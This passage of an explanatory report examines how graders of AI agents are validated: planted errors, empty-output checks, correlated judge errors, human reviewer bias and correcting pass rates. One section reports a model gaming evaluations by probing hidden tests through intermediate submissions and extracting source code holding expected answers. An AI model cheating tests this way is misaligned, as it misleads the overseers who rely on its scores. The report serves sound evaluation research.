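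They are much weaker when every role misunderstands the task in the same way. In the earlier example of revenue by region, the agent added up order values before refunds. A grader that also counts revenue before refunds can query the database, recompute the total and confirm the wrong figure. A reviewer with the same understanding will find the report well supported in either order. If the agent, grader and reviewer each misread 10% of tasks independently, all three would misread the same task once in 1,000 tasks. If they always misread the same tasks, this would happen 100 times in 1,000. The next section covers how far the errors of different models overlap.

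Some evidence is also unavailable during the test. A payment may go through and then bounce three days later, or a message may reach the right person but leave out something only that person knew to ask for. Verify by Doing also requires repeating attempts and inspecting the results separately, which is difficult when an action cannot be undone.

Finally, all of these methods compare one grader with another. If the old grader accepted 80% of failed work and the new one accepts 60%, a perfect comparison would choose the new one but wouldn't show that its rate is still 60%. To measure that rate, a developer needs some work that someone or something outside the loop has correctly identified as failed.

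## How can tests, planted errors and other models check a grader?

A developer who has no labelled failures can make some by taking the record of a run the agent completed correctly and putting one known mistake into it. Software engineers have tested their test suites this way for decades and call it mutation testing. Other checks give the grader an empty output, a correct output, or the same output twice. None of these methods requires a person to judge every run, but each can find only certain kinds of error.

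### Planted errors

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles every refund request correctly. Changing one step at a time, for example by issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, produced 300 faulty runs alongside 100 correct ones. A model judge with 14 billion parameters read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four kinds of fault, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs.

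The judge detected none of these four faults, although this result looks like partial detection. The faults don't change the reply, so the judge received the same text for a faulty run as for the correct run it came from, and it flagged both equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which here gives zero. A smaller judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the correct ones.

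When the larger judge could read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of the 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi added invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge caught one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. A test that planted only procedural faults would have missed this weakness.

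Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in correct runs on MedAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks in electronic health records. Six judges graded the runs with different amounts of information. The two middle columns below show the judges' flag rate on faulty runs minus their rate on the originals, in percentage points, when they were told to examine each step.

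| What the judge reads | Error leaves the final answer unchanged | Error changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the health record's responses | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

The responses in the record helped judges most in catching errors that change the answer, because a judge needs them to check whether a reported value is right. Adding the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at catching these errors, perhaps because they trusted the agent's explanation. This supports the decision in *CoEvoSkills* to hide the agent's reasoning from the grader.

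Planted errors show how often a grader misses errors of the kinds planted, but an agent's own errors may be harder to catch. Mohammadi also had a model run the support desk for 60 episodes. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, and none of the planted faults had ended that way. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which plants defects in software design diagrams, likewise warns that a test full of easy defects can make a judge look better than it is.

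It is also safer to plant errors in finished work than in the agent's tools, because the agent may recover from a faulty tool. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a judge detected an average of 74.3 of the 89 faults that researchers planted in finished conversations. When they gave the agent faulty tools instead, the agent sometimes worked out the correct value from the context, and the judge passed the run. Such a pass doesn't show that the judge missed a failure.

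### Empty and perfect outputs

An agent that does nothing is easy to run, and any task it passes is worth checking. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench that Im used. It passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The benchmark also counted the empty responses as successful because they left the database unchanged too.

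*Navital Gym* (2026), a set of tasks from Indian workplaces, requires both a decision and a reason code, so an agent cannot pass by declining an order it has not read. Its developers also run agents that always refuse or always give the most common answer, and aim for none to solve more than 25% of the tasks. On 50 payment tasks, the refusing agent and an empty agent solved none, and the most-common-answer agent solved two.

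This test finds graders that accept missing work, but not those that accept plausible work that contains mistakes. On *Navital Gym*'s public tax tasks, an agent that read everything but made two mistakes still scored 80%. That score could be correct if the mistakes affected few tasks, so a developer would have to trace which tasks the agent should have failed because of them. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, adds a more demanding test, in which its judge also grades a fabricated output that looks complete but has false content. The fabricated output must score clearly below real attempts.

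The opposite check is to grade an output known to be correct. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of biological image analysis, runs its reference answers through its own grader. The answers scored about 1.0 on every task with an answer file, while an empty folder scored zero on every task. These results rule out graders that pass or fail everything, and many faults in file handling. But most tasks have more than one correct solution, and a grader that accepts the reference answer may still reject the others.

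In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, the code-based verifiers passed every human demonstration, the model judge passed 97.8% of them, and both rejected every empty episode. On 3,689 episodes by real agents, however, the judge alone passed 201 and the verifiers alone passed 52. A human audit of an earlier version of the tasks found that when the two graders disagreed, the one that had passed the episode was usually right. Both graders were therefore rejecting some good work, even though they had done well on the demonstrations.

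### Harmless edits and repeated grading

A grader's verdict should not change when an edit leaves the quality of the work unchanged. Ghafouri made 60 such edits by reordering the fields of a request or adding a trailing zero to a number. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) planted defects in 134 programs that a contest had accepted, and compared their effect on the judges' scores with the effect of an edit that provably changes nothing. The main analysis leaves out about a third of the results because the judge had not given the original program a passing score, so a change in its score after the defect was planted meant little.

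If a harmless edit changes the verdict, the grader is sensitive to form. An unchanged verdict is weak evidence in the grader's favour, because a grader that passes everything never changes its verdict. A more informative test is to make a harmless edit to one copy of the work and a harmful edit to another, then check that only the harmful edit changes the verdict.

Grading the same work again reveals random variation and changes in the software behind the judge. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the program that runs the model. The judge repeated its verdict on only 289 of 400 runs, compared with 392 of 400 for the step-checking judge. The reply-only judge's flag rate on the four faults it could not see fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A developer might have mistaken this drop for a change in the judge's ability to find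 faults, which was zero both times.

Swapping the order of two outputs, as in the Double Ratchet audit, shows whether the judge favors one position. Neither check exposes a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Tests are graders too

Running a program or inspecting a database can expose failures even when the agent's final message confidently reports success. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, notes that comparing the final database with the goal avoids relying on judges that miss errors, though it cannot show where the agent went wrong. Tests also check only what their authors included. Ghafouri removed a required laboratory check from 38 runs, and MedAgentBench's grader accepted all of them because the order that followed was still correct.

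Zhu and colleagues give a simple example of a weak test. The function relu returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a test uses only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass.

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, includes both the do-nothing check and the known-good check. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request, and its tests fail on the original code and pass on the fix a human developer wrote. Two audits by OpenAI still found many faulty tests.

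SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks, each of which three engineers reviewed in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem the engineers reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

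In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't ask for. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, and nobody audited the benchmark's other 362. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, the audit was likely to find tests that were too strict, and it reveals little about false passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

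Strict tests can also make passes misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July after auditing it too. In that audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis but could consult it afterwards, so the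 two counts are not fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-led review. This suggests that AI agents may be worse than engineers at finding test faults that cause false passes.

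Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro by the time of the audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks, so the scores were not simply too low. OpenAI also had an interest in finding tests that wrongly fail its models, which is another reason for an outside audit of the tasks that models pass.

### When an agent passes the tests by cheating

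A test can also grade honest work correctly and still accept a solution that exploits it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On some tasks, the model either used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests or extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

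| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. A test pass obtained by cheating is a false pass if the goal is to measure whether the model did the task as set. But counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model is capable of, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

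METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The first two also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, since any case it missed counted as a success. More test runs would narrow the intervals but would not settle which treatment is right.

### Does a second model help?

Using another model can reduce self-preference, but how much else it adds depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

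Suppose three judges each miss 10% of failed runs, and a run passes if at least two of them pass it. If their errors are independent, the majority misses a failure when exactly two judges miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The panel's false-pass rate is then 2.8%. If the judges all miss the same failures, the rate is 10%, and the two extra judges don't help. For the 700 failed runs in the earlier example, these rates mean about 20 and 70 false passes. A panel can even be worse than one judge. If exactly two judges miss each failure that any of them misses, the majority vote misses 15% of failures.

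Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much judges' errors overlap when they choose the better of two responses. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The errors of ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

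If the three judges in the example had this correlation, each pair would miss the same failure about 6% of the time instead of 1%. The majority vote would miss between 6% and 14% of failures, depending on how often all three erred together. In practice, Hossain and colleagues found that the majority vote of the three advanced models was right 93.3% of the time on one dataset, slightly better than their average of 92%. On another, it was right 68% of the time, while the average judge scored 71%.

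In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found even less independence among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. On every dataset, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel, but a developer can't tell which judge is best without some correct answers to check against.

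Choosing judges from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still beat every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference for advanced models, with correlations of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between companies. The correlation between advanced and open models was only 0.07, so a weaker judge may add more new information than another strong one.

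These studies used short texts, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found shared errors in grading web agents. All 15 automated graders accepted failed runs by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. The difference averaged five points, but was clearly distinguishable from chance for only seven graders. All 15 also accepted the weakest agent's failures less often. A developer who switches to a better agent could therefore get more false passes from an unchanged grader, and a second grader would probably shift in the same direction.

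The number of votes can be especially misleading when every member of a panel runs on the same model, as GDPevo's six reviewer agents do. Zhou and colleagues accept a group of tasks if at least five of the six approve it. If each reviewer wrongly approved 10% of faulty groups and their mistakes were independent, about one faulty group in 18,000 would get through. If they all made the same mistakes, one in ten would get through. Separate contexts may make the reviewers somewhat more independent, but Zhou and colleagues would have to plant faults in some groups to find out by how much.

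Planted errors can measure this overlap directly, because they show which failures every judge misses. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels that check facts without access to sources, and uses corrupted claims to find where their members miss the same errors. It then checks the riskier approvals against evidence. This is more useful than adding another vote, since the evidence can contain information that none of the judges had. Sampling one judge several times helps least. When Mohammadi sampled the same judge three times, the majority verdict missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

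### Disagreement does not always mean error

Two graders can disagree because one is wrong or because they measure different things. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, researchers at NVIDIA scored 145 skills in two ways. A program applied about fifty rules covering, for example, required fields, length and section headings. A model judge assessed whether the instructions were clear, the examples useful and the scope well defined. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

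The low correlation between the rule-based scores and the judge's scores is better evidence that they measure different things than that either is wrong. For example, an instruction to "handle errors appropriately" satisfies a rule that looks for words about error handling, but the judge can fairly mark it down because it doesn't explain what to do. Three judge models largely agreed in how they ranked the skills, so random noise in the judge is unlikely to explain the low correlation. Most of the rule-based scores fell within a few points of 79 out of 100, and this narrow spread may have lowered the correlation further.

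The correlation doesn't show that either score is valid, because neither method runs the skill. Even a high correlation could mean only that both methods reward polished documents that don't help an agent. The same researchers also compare an agent's results with and without a skill, and the skill improved the combined score in 72.8% of 947 comparisons. Checking each document score against that improvement would show which one predicts whether a skill is useful, if the graders used in the comparison are sound.

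## How far can human reviewers be relied on to check a grader?

Planted errors show whether a grader detects known faults, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fault in an agent's ordinary work. Developers usually ask people to decide, then report how often the grader agreed with them. This agreement rate is only as reliable as the human labels, and reviewers can disagree with each other or follow a verdict they have already seen.

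### Four comparisons from 2026

Four recent benchmarks compared model judges with people, but the people did not all answer the same question. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores how an agent works at each turn, for example whether it pursues the right goal and checks its results. Three experts scored 50 turns from 25 tasks, and the judge's scores closely matched their averages (kappa 0.851). The experts and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, used the same rubrics, and the judge had drafted the rubrics for 280 of the 320 tasks from expert examples. The high agreement therefore shows that the judge applies a rubric much as people do, but it does not show that the rubric measures the right things.

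In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), four annotators divided 128 agent runs on a simulated iPhone between them and labelled whether the agent had completed the whole task. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed with them on 89% of the runs. Only one person seems to have labelled each run, so the study does not measure how often the annotators would have agreed with each other. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, but because they labelled different runs, this could reflect differences in task difficulty as much as differences between the annotators.

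*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed labels. It divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For each step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A more experienced reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's answers. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for identifying the subgoal.

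In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took recorded sessions in which an agent behaved badly, cut each off just before the bad decision, and asked another model for the next turn. Three judge models scored that turn from 0 to 5, and it passed if their average was at least 4. Two people also scored each of 84 turns, without seeing the judges' scores or which model wrote the turn.

| Study | What people labelled | People per item | Did they see the judge's verdict? | Judge's agreement with people |
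|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 50 turns | 3 | Procedure does not mention it | Kappa 0.851 |
| Jang and colleagues | 128 whole runs | 1 | Not stated | Kappa 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | Every step on 305 tasks | 2 | Researchers banned help from language models | F1 of 62% to 97%, depending on the question |
| Min and colleagues | 84 single turns | 2 | No | Kappa 0.40 |

These figures do not show which judge is best, because the questions differ in difficulty. The same judge can do well on one question and badly on another about the same run. On OSWorld-Pro's tasks, the best judge identified the right subgoal almost as well as the human reviewers did. But its F1 score on feasibility, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, was only 62%, compared with 92% for the reviewers. People labelled 15.3% of cases infeasible, while the judge labelled only 5.1% infeasible.

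### The outlier among the iPhone judges

Jang and colleagues regraded the same 128 runs with five other models. Four had kappas between 0.67 and 0.79, but GPT-5.4, the larger version of the judge they had chosen, reached only 0.51.

GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa because it was too strict. It rejected 27 runs that the annotators had passed and accepted only one that they had failed. The chosen judge wrongly rejected eight and wrongly accepted six. The study's counts imply that the annotators failed 76 runs, so the false-pass rate was about 1% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for the chosen judge. A developer deciding which runs can safely skip a human check might prefer GPT-5.4, but it would be a poor choice for estimating the agent's success rate because it failed about half of the runs the annotators had passed.

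The chosen judge's errors also depended on the type of task. It wrongly accepted three single-app runs and wrongly rejected five multi-app runs, and made no errors in the other direction on either type. Its scores would therefore overstate how much better the agent is at single-app tasks, even though the overall error figures look balanced.

All 128 runs came from an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's kappa was 0.49 on 32 runs by an agent using Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on 32 runs by one using GPT-5.4 Mini. Those samples are small, and the annotators had not calibrated their standards in the same way. Still, developers should not assume that a kappa measured on one agent will hold for another.

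### When a grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other

Min and colleagues report that their panel of judges agreed with a human annotator in 81.0% of comparisons, the same rate at which the two annotators agreed with each other. After correction for chance, agreement was higher between the panel and the annotator (kappa of 0.40) than between the two annotators (0.31). The researchers take this as support for their automated grading.

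Their percentages imply the following counts. Each of the 84 responses appears twice, once for each annotator.

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel passes | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| Panel fails | 11 | 119 | 130 |
| Total | 28 | 140 | 168 |

Only 17 of the panel's 38 passes (44.7%) matched a human pass. The panel passed 21 of the 140 responses that people failed, a false-pass rate of 15%, but good responses were so rare that these false passes outnumbered the true ones. A grader that failed every response would have agreed with people 83.3% of the time, slightly more often than the panel did.

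The annotators are an uncertain reference too. They both passed six responses, both failed 62 and disagreed on 16. When one passed a response, the other also passed it only 42.9% of the time. Some of the panel's apparent false passes may therefore be human mistakes, but not all of them can be, because both annotators must have failed at least three and at most eight of the 19 different responses the panel passed.

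When people agree poorly, it is easy to match their level of agreement. A panel also has an advantage over a single person, because averaging three scores cancels some random error. It can agree with each annotator better than the annotators agree with each other, even if it is consistently too lenient. This panel's scores averaged 2.46, while the annotators' averaged 1.68.

The panel may still be good enough to compare models. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under every passing rule that Min and colleagues tried, although all the rules used the same three judges. But if a developer used the panel's passes as training examples of good behaviour, more than half of those examples would probably be ones that a human reviewer would reject.

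Agreement across the whole benchmark may also be lower than these figures. The researchers sampled 100 cases and left out 16 because at least one of the two annotators did not confirm that the original agent had behaved badly.

### Reviewers disagree, and can be wrong together

An opinion article in the Hindustan Times by Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate. Another fails it because a citizen who relied on it could apply too late. Both have read the answer correctly, so to settle the disagreement, someone has to decide what the chatbot was supposed to achieve.

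People also disagree on questions that sound purely factual. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how 284 papers on longer generated texts had used human evaluation. For many questions, coders only had to check whether a paper reported a certain detail, such as the number of annotators. After three weeks of training, they agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes/no answers, with a kappa of only 0.51.

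Of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, only 46% reported how well their annotators agreed, and about 30% explained how they had resolved disagreements. These papers concern text rather than agents' actions, but papers that used human labels to check a model judge showed no obvious improvement in reporting. Agreement figures were even rarer in an earlier review cited by the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020). Only 18% of its 135 papers gave them, and those figures were usually low.

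Reviewers can agree on labels that are wrong. In the earlier example of revenue by region, two reviewers who did not know that revenue excludes refunds would both pass the wrong query. They could make the same mistake on every similar query and still have a kappa of 1. Reviewers who share an employer, a training course or a rubric are more likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge. The high agreement in the OSWorld-Pro study is therefore limited evidence that its labels are right, since its annotators and reviewers worked from the same guidelines.

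### Long runs and changing criteria

A reviewer can easily miss a forbidden action in a run with hundreds of steps, especially if the agent finishes with a plausible message. Wang and colleagues first had experienced reviewers read and comment on an annotator's labels. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular faults but struggled to give comprehensive feedback, so the researchers had them label the whole run themselves before comparing answers.

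Annotators using this careful method spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. If the second person takes as long as the first, labelling 100 runs would take 1,000 to 4,000 hours. A simple pass or fail label takes less time but gives a reviewer less reason to inspect every step.

Labelling short extracts, as the ClawTrack and TraceDance studies did, is cheaper than labelling whole runs. But a reviewer who sees only the next turn cannot tell whether the agent would have corrected a mistake two turns later. To judge whether the agent completed its task, someone has to check the outcome of the whole run.

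Reviewers also change their criteria as they read. Mei and colleagues needed four rounds to settle their list of questions. In each round, two researchers coded five papers, discussed their differences, and revised or added questions. Shankar and colleagues named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading the outputs also helps them define those criteria.

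Changing the criteria partway through a review often improves them, but labels from before and after the change no longer mean the same thing. If a reviewer decides halfway through that a missing deadline is a failure, the earlier labels will be more lenient than the later ones. A grader could then appear to have become more lenient simply because the reviewer became stricter.

### Reviewers follow a verdict they have seen

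Many developers save time by asking people to approve or correct a model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of this practice with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about health and vaccines and 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

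The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when annotators could not see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. Seeing suggestions made annotators more confident but did not save time, although those who saw them also had to answer an extra question about them.

The researchers then used the human labels to score GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. The score for Meta's Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

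Some suggestions may have helped people notice a theme they would otherwise have missed. Because the task was subjective, the experiment cannot distinguish these cases from deference. Experts checking whether an agent cancelled the wrong booking might also resist suggestions better than crowdworkers interpreting conversations. But the effect is large enough that a developer should hide the grader's verdict from reviewers unless there is evidence that those reviewers can ignore it.

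In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the grader gave 100 wrong verdicts. Suppose reviewers see the grader's verdicts and accept half of the wrong ones. The grader's measured agreement would rise from 90% to 95%, and its measured false-pass rate would fall from 10% to about 5%, even though the grader had not changed. The reviewers would also agree with each other more often, because they had all seen the same verdicts. Both usual warning signs would therefore become weaker.

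### A procedure for blind review

Reviewers should first write down what the agent must achieve and what it must not do. They should base these criteria on the task and its policies rather than on the grader's rubric, since copying the rubric would also copy its omissions. For an airline agent, one rule might be that a forbidden cancellation fails the run, however helpful the final message is. Reviewers can test their criteria on practice runs that do not count towards the result, as Wu and colleagues did with five turns. If a later run exposes a gap in the criteria, they should record the change and relabel the earlier runs.

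Someone other than the reviewers should then draw separate random samples from the runs the grader passed and those it failed. In the 1,000-run example, a random sample of 100 from all the runs would contain about seven false passes. A sample of 50 passes and 50 fails would contain about ten, so the reviewers would learn more about the errors that matter most. They also need the fails to estimate how much good work the grader rejects.

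The results need to be weighted by how common passes and fails are among all runs. Without this weighting, the sample of 50 passes and 50 fails would give a false-pass rate of about 18% instead of 10%. The next section explains how to correct scores and choose sample sizes.

Before the reviewers start, the organiser should shuffle the two samples together and hide the grader's verdicts and explanations. Reviewers who know a run comes from the "passed" pile have in effect seen the verdict. The organiser should also hide which version of the agent produced each run, in case reviewers expect the new one to be better. Reviewers need the full trajectory and the final state of any files or databases. A model-written summary would save time, but it could leave out the step the grader missed.

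Two people should label each run without seeing each other's answers. If they differ, they can compare evidence and correct simple oversights, but the organiser should keep their original labels, because agreement calculated after the discussion would show only that they had settled their differences. Two people can still miss the same event, so it is worth adding a few runs with planted errors to measure how often the reviewers overlook a fault.

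Some disagreements will remain, and a majority vote would hide them. In the Hindustan Times, Tallam suggests looking for the cause instead. If a reviewer overlooked a date, the label needs correcting, but if the rubric has a gap, earlier work needs rechecking. If the dispute is about priorities, such as whether a customer-service agent should offer a refund immediately, the organisation responsible for the agent should decide.

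Cases that reviewers cannot settle should stay in the results as unresolved. Suppose reviewers examine 50 runs that the grader passed, and judge 36 successful, eight failed and six unresolved. The share of false passes is then between 16% and 28%. Dropping the unresolved runs would give 18%, which looks more precise but assumes that the unresolved runs failed no more often than the others.

After each change to the grader, the reviewers should label newly drawn runs. Developers tend to fix the errors that the last review exposed, so the revised grader will usually look better on the runs from that review than on others. The old runs are still useful for checking that earlier faults have not returned. Reviewers also need new runs when the agent changes, because the new version may fail in ways the old one did not.

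### Who should hold the labels?

Even good labels are no longer an independent test of a grader once developers use them to improve it. In the Double Ratchet audit, the researchers used the report sections to revise the judge's instructions, so those sections were no longer a fresh test.

A safer arrangement is to give the labels to someone who works on neither the agent nor the grader. The developers send each new grader to this person, who runs it on the labelled examples and returns only the total numbers of correct and incorrect passes and fails. If the developers saw the individual errors, they could fix exactly those cases. Even the totals reveal a little about the labels each time, so the person holding them should limit the number of tests and record each one.

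A separate team in the same company can do this, and it would prevent most accidental reuse. But that team still works for a company that gains from a good result. An outside holder has less to gain, as long as its income does not depend on the developer's approval.

Privacy can make an outside check difficult. Min and colleagues built their tests from real users' sessions and cannot release them, so outsiders cannot relabel the same responses. Jang and colleagues used a fictional user and published their apps, tasks and rubrics, which makes their work much easier to repeat. But a later model could learn published answers. One compromise is to publish the labelling instructions and a small set of labelled examples, and keep the rest private.

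The teams behind all four benchmarks organised their own human checks, and any team that builds a judge benefits if the judge looks reliable. The nine models that ByteDance's researchers tested with TraceDance also included one of their company's own. It came sixth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

Outside evaluators have published work that helps readers decide how far to trust an automated test result. METR showed that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends strongly on how cheating is treated, and Epoch AI labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Neither compared a model judge with blind human labels in this work.

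A buyer who cannot see a developer's labels can still ask how the reviewers produced them. Tallam recommends asking about the reviewers' qualifications, whether they saw a model's suggestions, how often they disagreed and when they last updated the examples. Buyers should also ask for separate counts of correct and incorrect passes and fails, because an overall agreement rate combines them. In the TraceDance study, the panel had 81% agreement with people even though most of its passes did not match a human pass.

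## How many labels are needed, and when must they be renewed?

Blind human labels show how often a grader accepts good work and how often it accepts failed work. A developer can use those two rates to correct the grader's score, as long as the rates still apply to the work being scored.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *t* the grader's true-pass rate and *f* its false-pass rate. The grader passes a share *t* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures, so the reported pass rate is

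*r* = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges. It comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the 1,000-run example, the grader passed 90% of successes and 10% of failures, so its reported 34% corrects to

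(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30.

An uncorrected score can be too high or too low. With these error rates, the grader overstates success rates below 50% and understates those above 50%. It understates high rates because an agent that rarely fails produces little failed work for the grader to pass by mistake and a lot of good work for it to reject by mistake.

After the developer optimised the agent's skill, correcting the reported 55% pass rate with the old error rates gave 56%, although the true rate was still 30%. Labels from the new runs would show that the false-pass rate is now 40%, and the formula would then give (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30.

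The old labels are still correct for the old runs, but they can't validate the grader after the update because the new agent fails in different ways. The developer can't detect this problem from the calculation, since 56% is a possible result.

### Borrowing error rates from another agent

The same problem arises when a developer compares two agents and labels the work of only one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

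The correction made the result worse because it divides by *t* − *f*, which was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers. If the wrong error rates put the numerator off by two points, the estimate is off by 2.5 points when *t* − *f* is 0.8, and by 20 points when it is 0.1.

Fiedler advises developers to compare *t* − *f* between models before sharing labels, but warns that this check is not enough. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal, and the check found no clear difference in *t* − *f*. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero. Comparing each rate separately is safer, because *t* and *f* can both rise by ten points without changing their difference.

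In a checklist for reports, Fiedler recommends that developers state whether and how they corrected a score, how many labels they used, and whether those labels came from the model under test. They should also give both error rates with intervals and explain which sources of random variation the intervals cover. If the rates are poor or unstable, Fiedler advises developers to weaken the claim rather than choose the method with the most favourable estimate.

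### How precise is a measured error rate?

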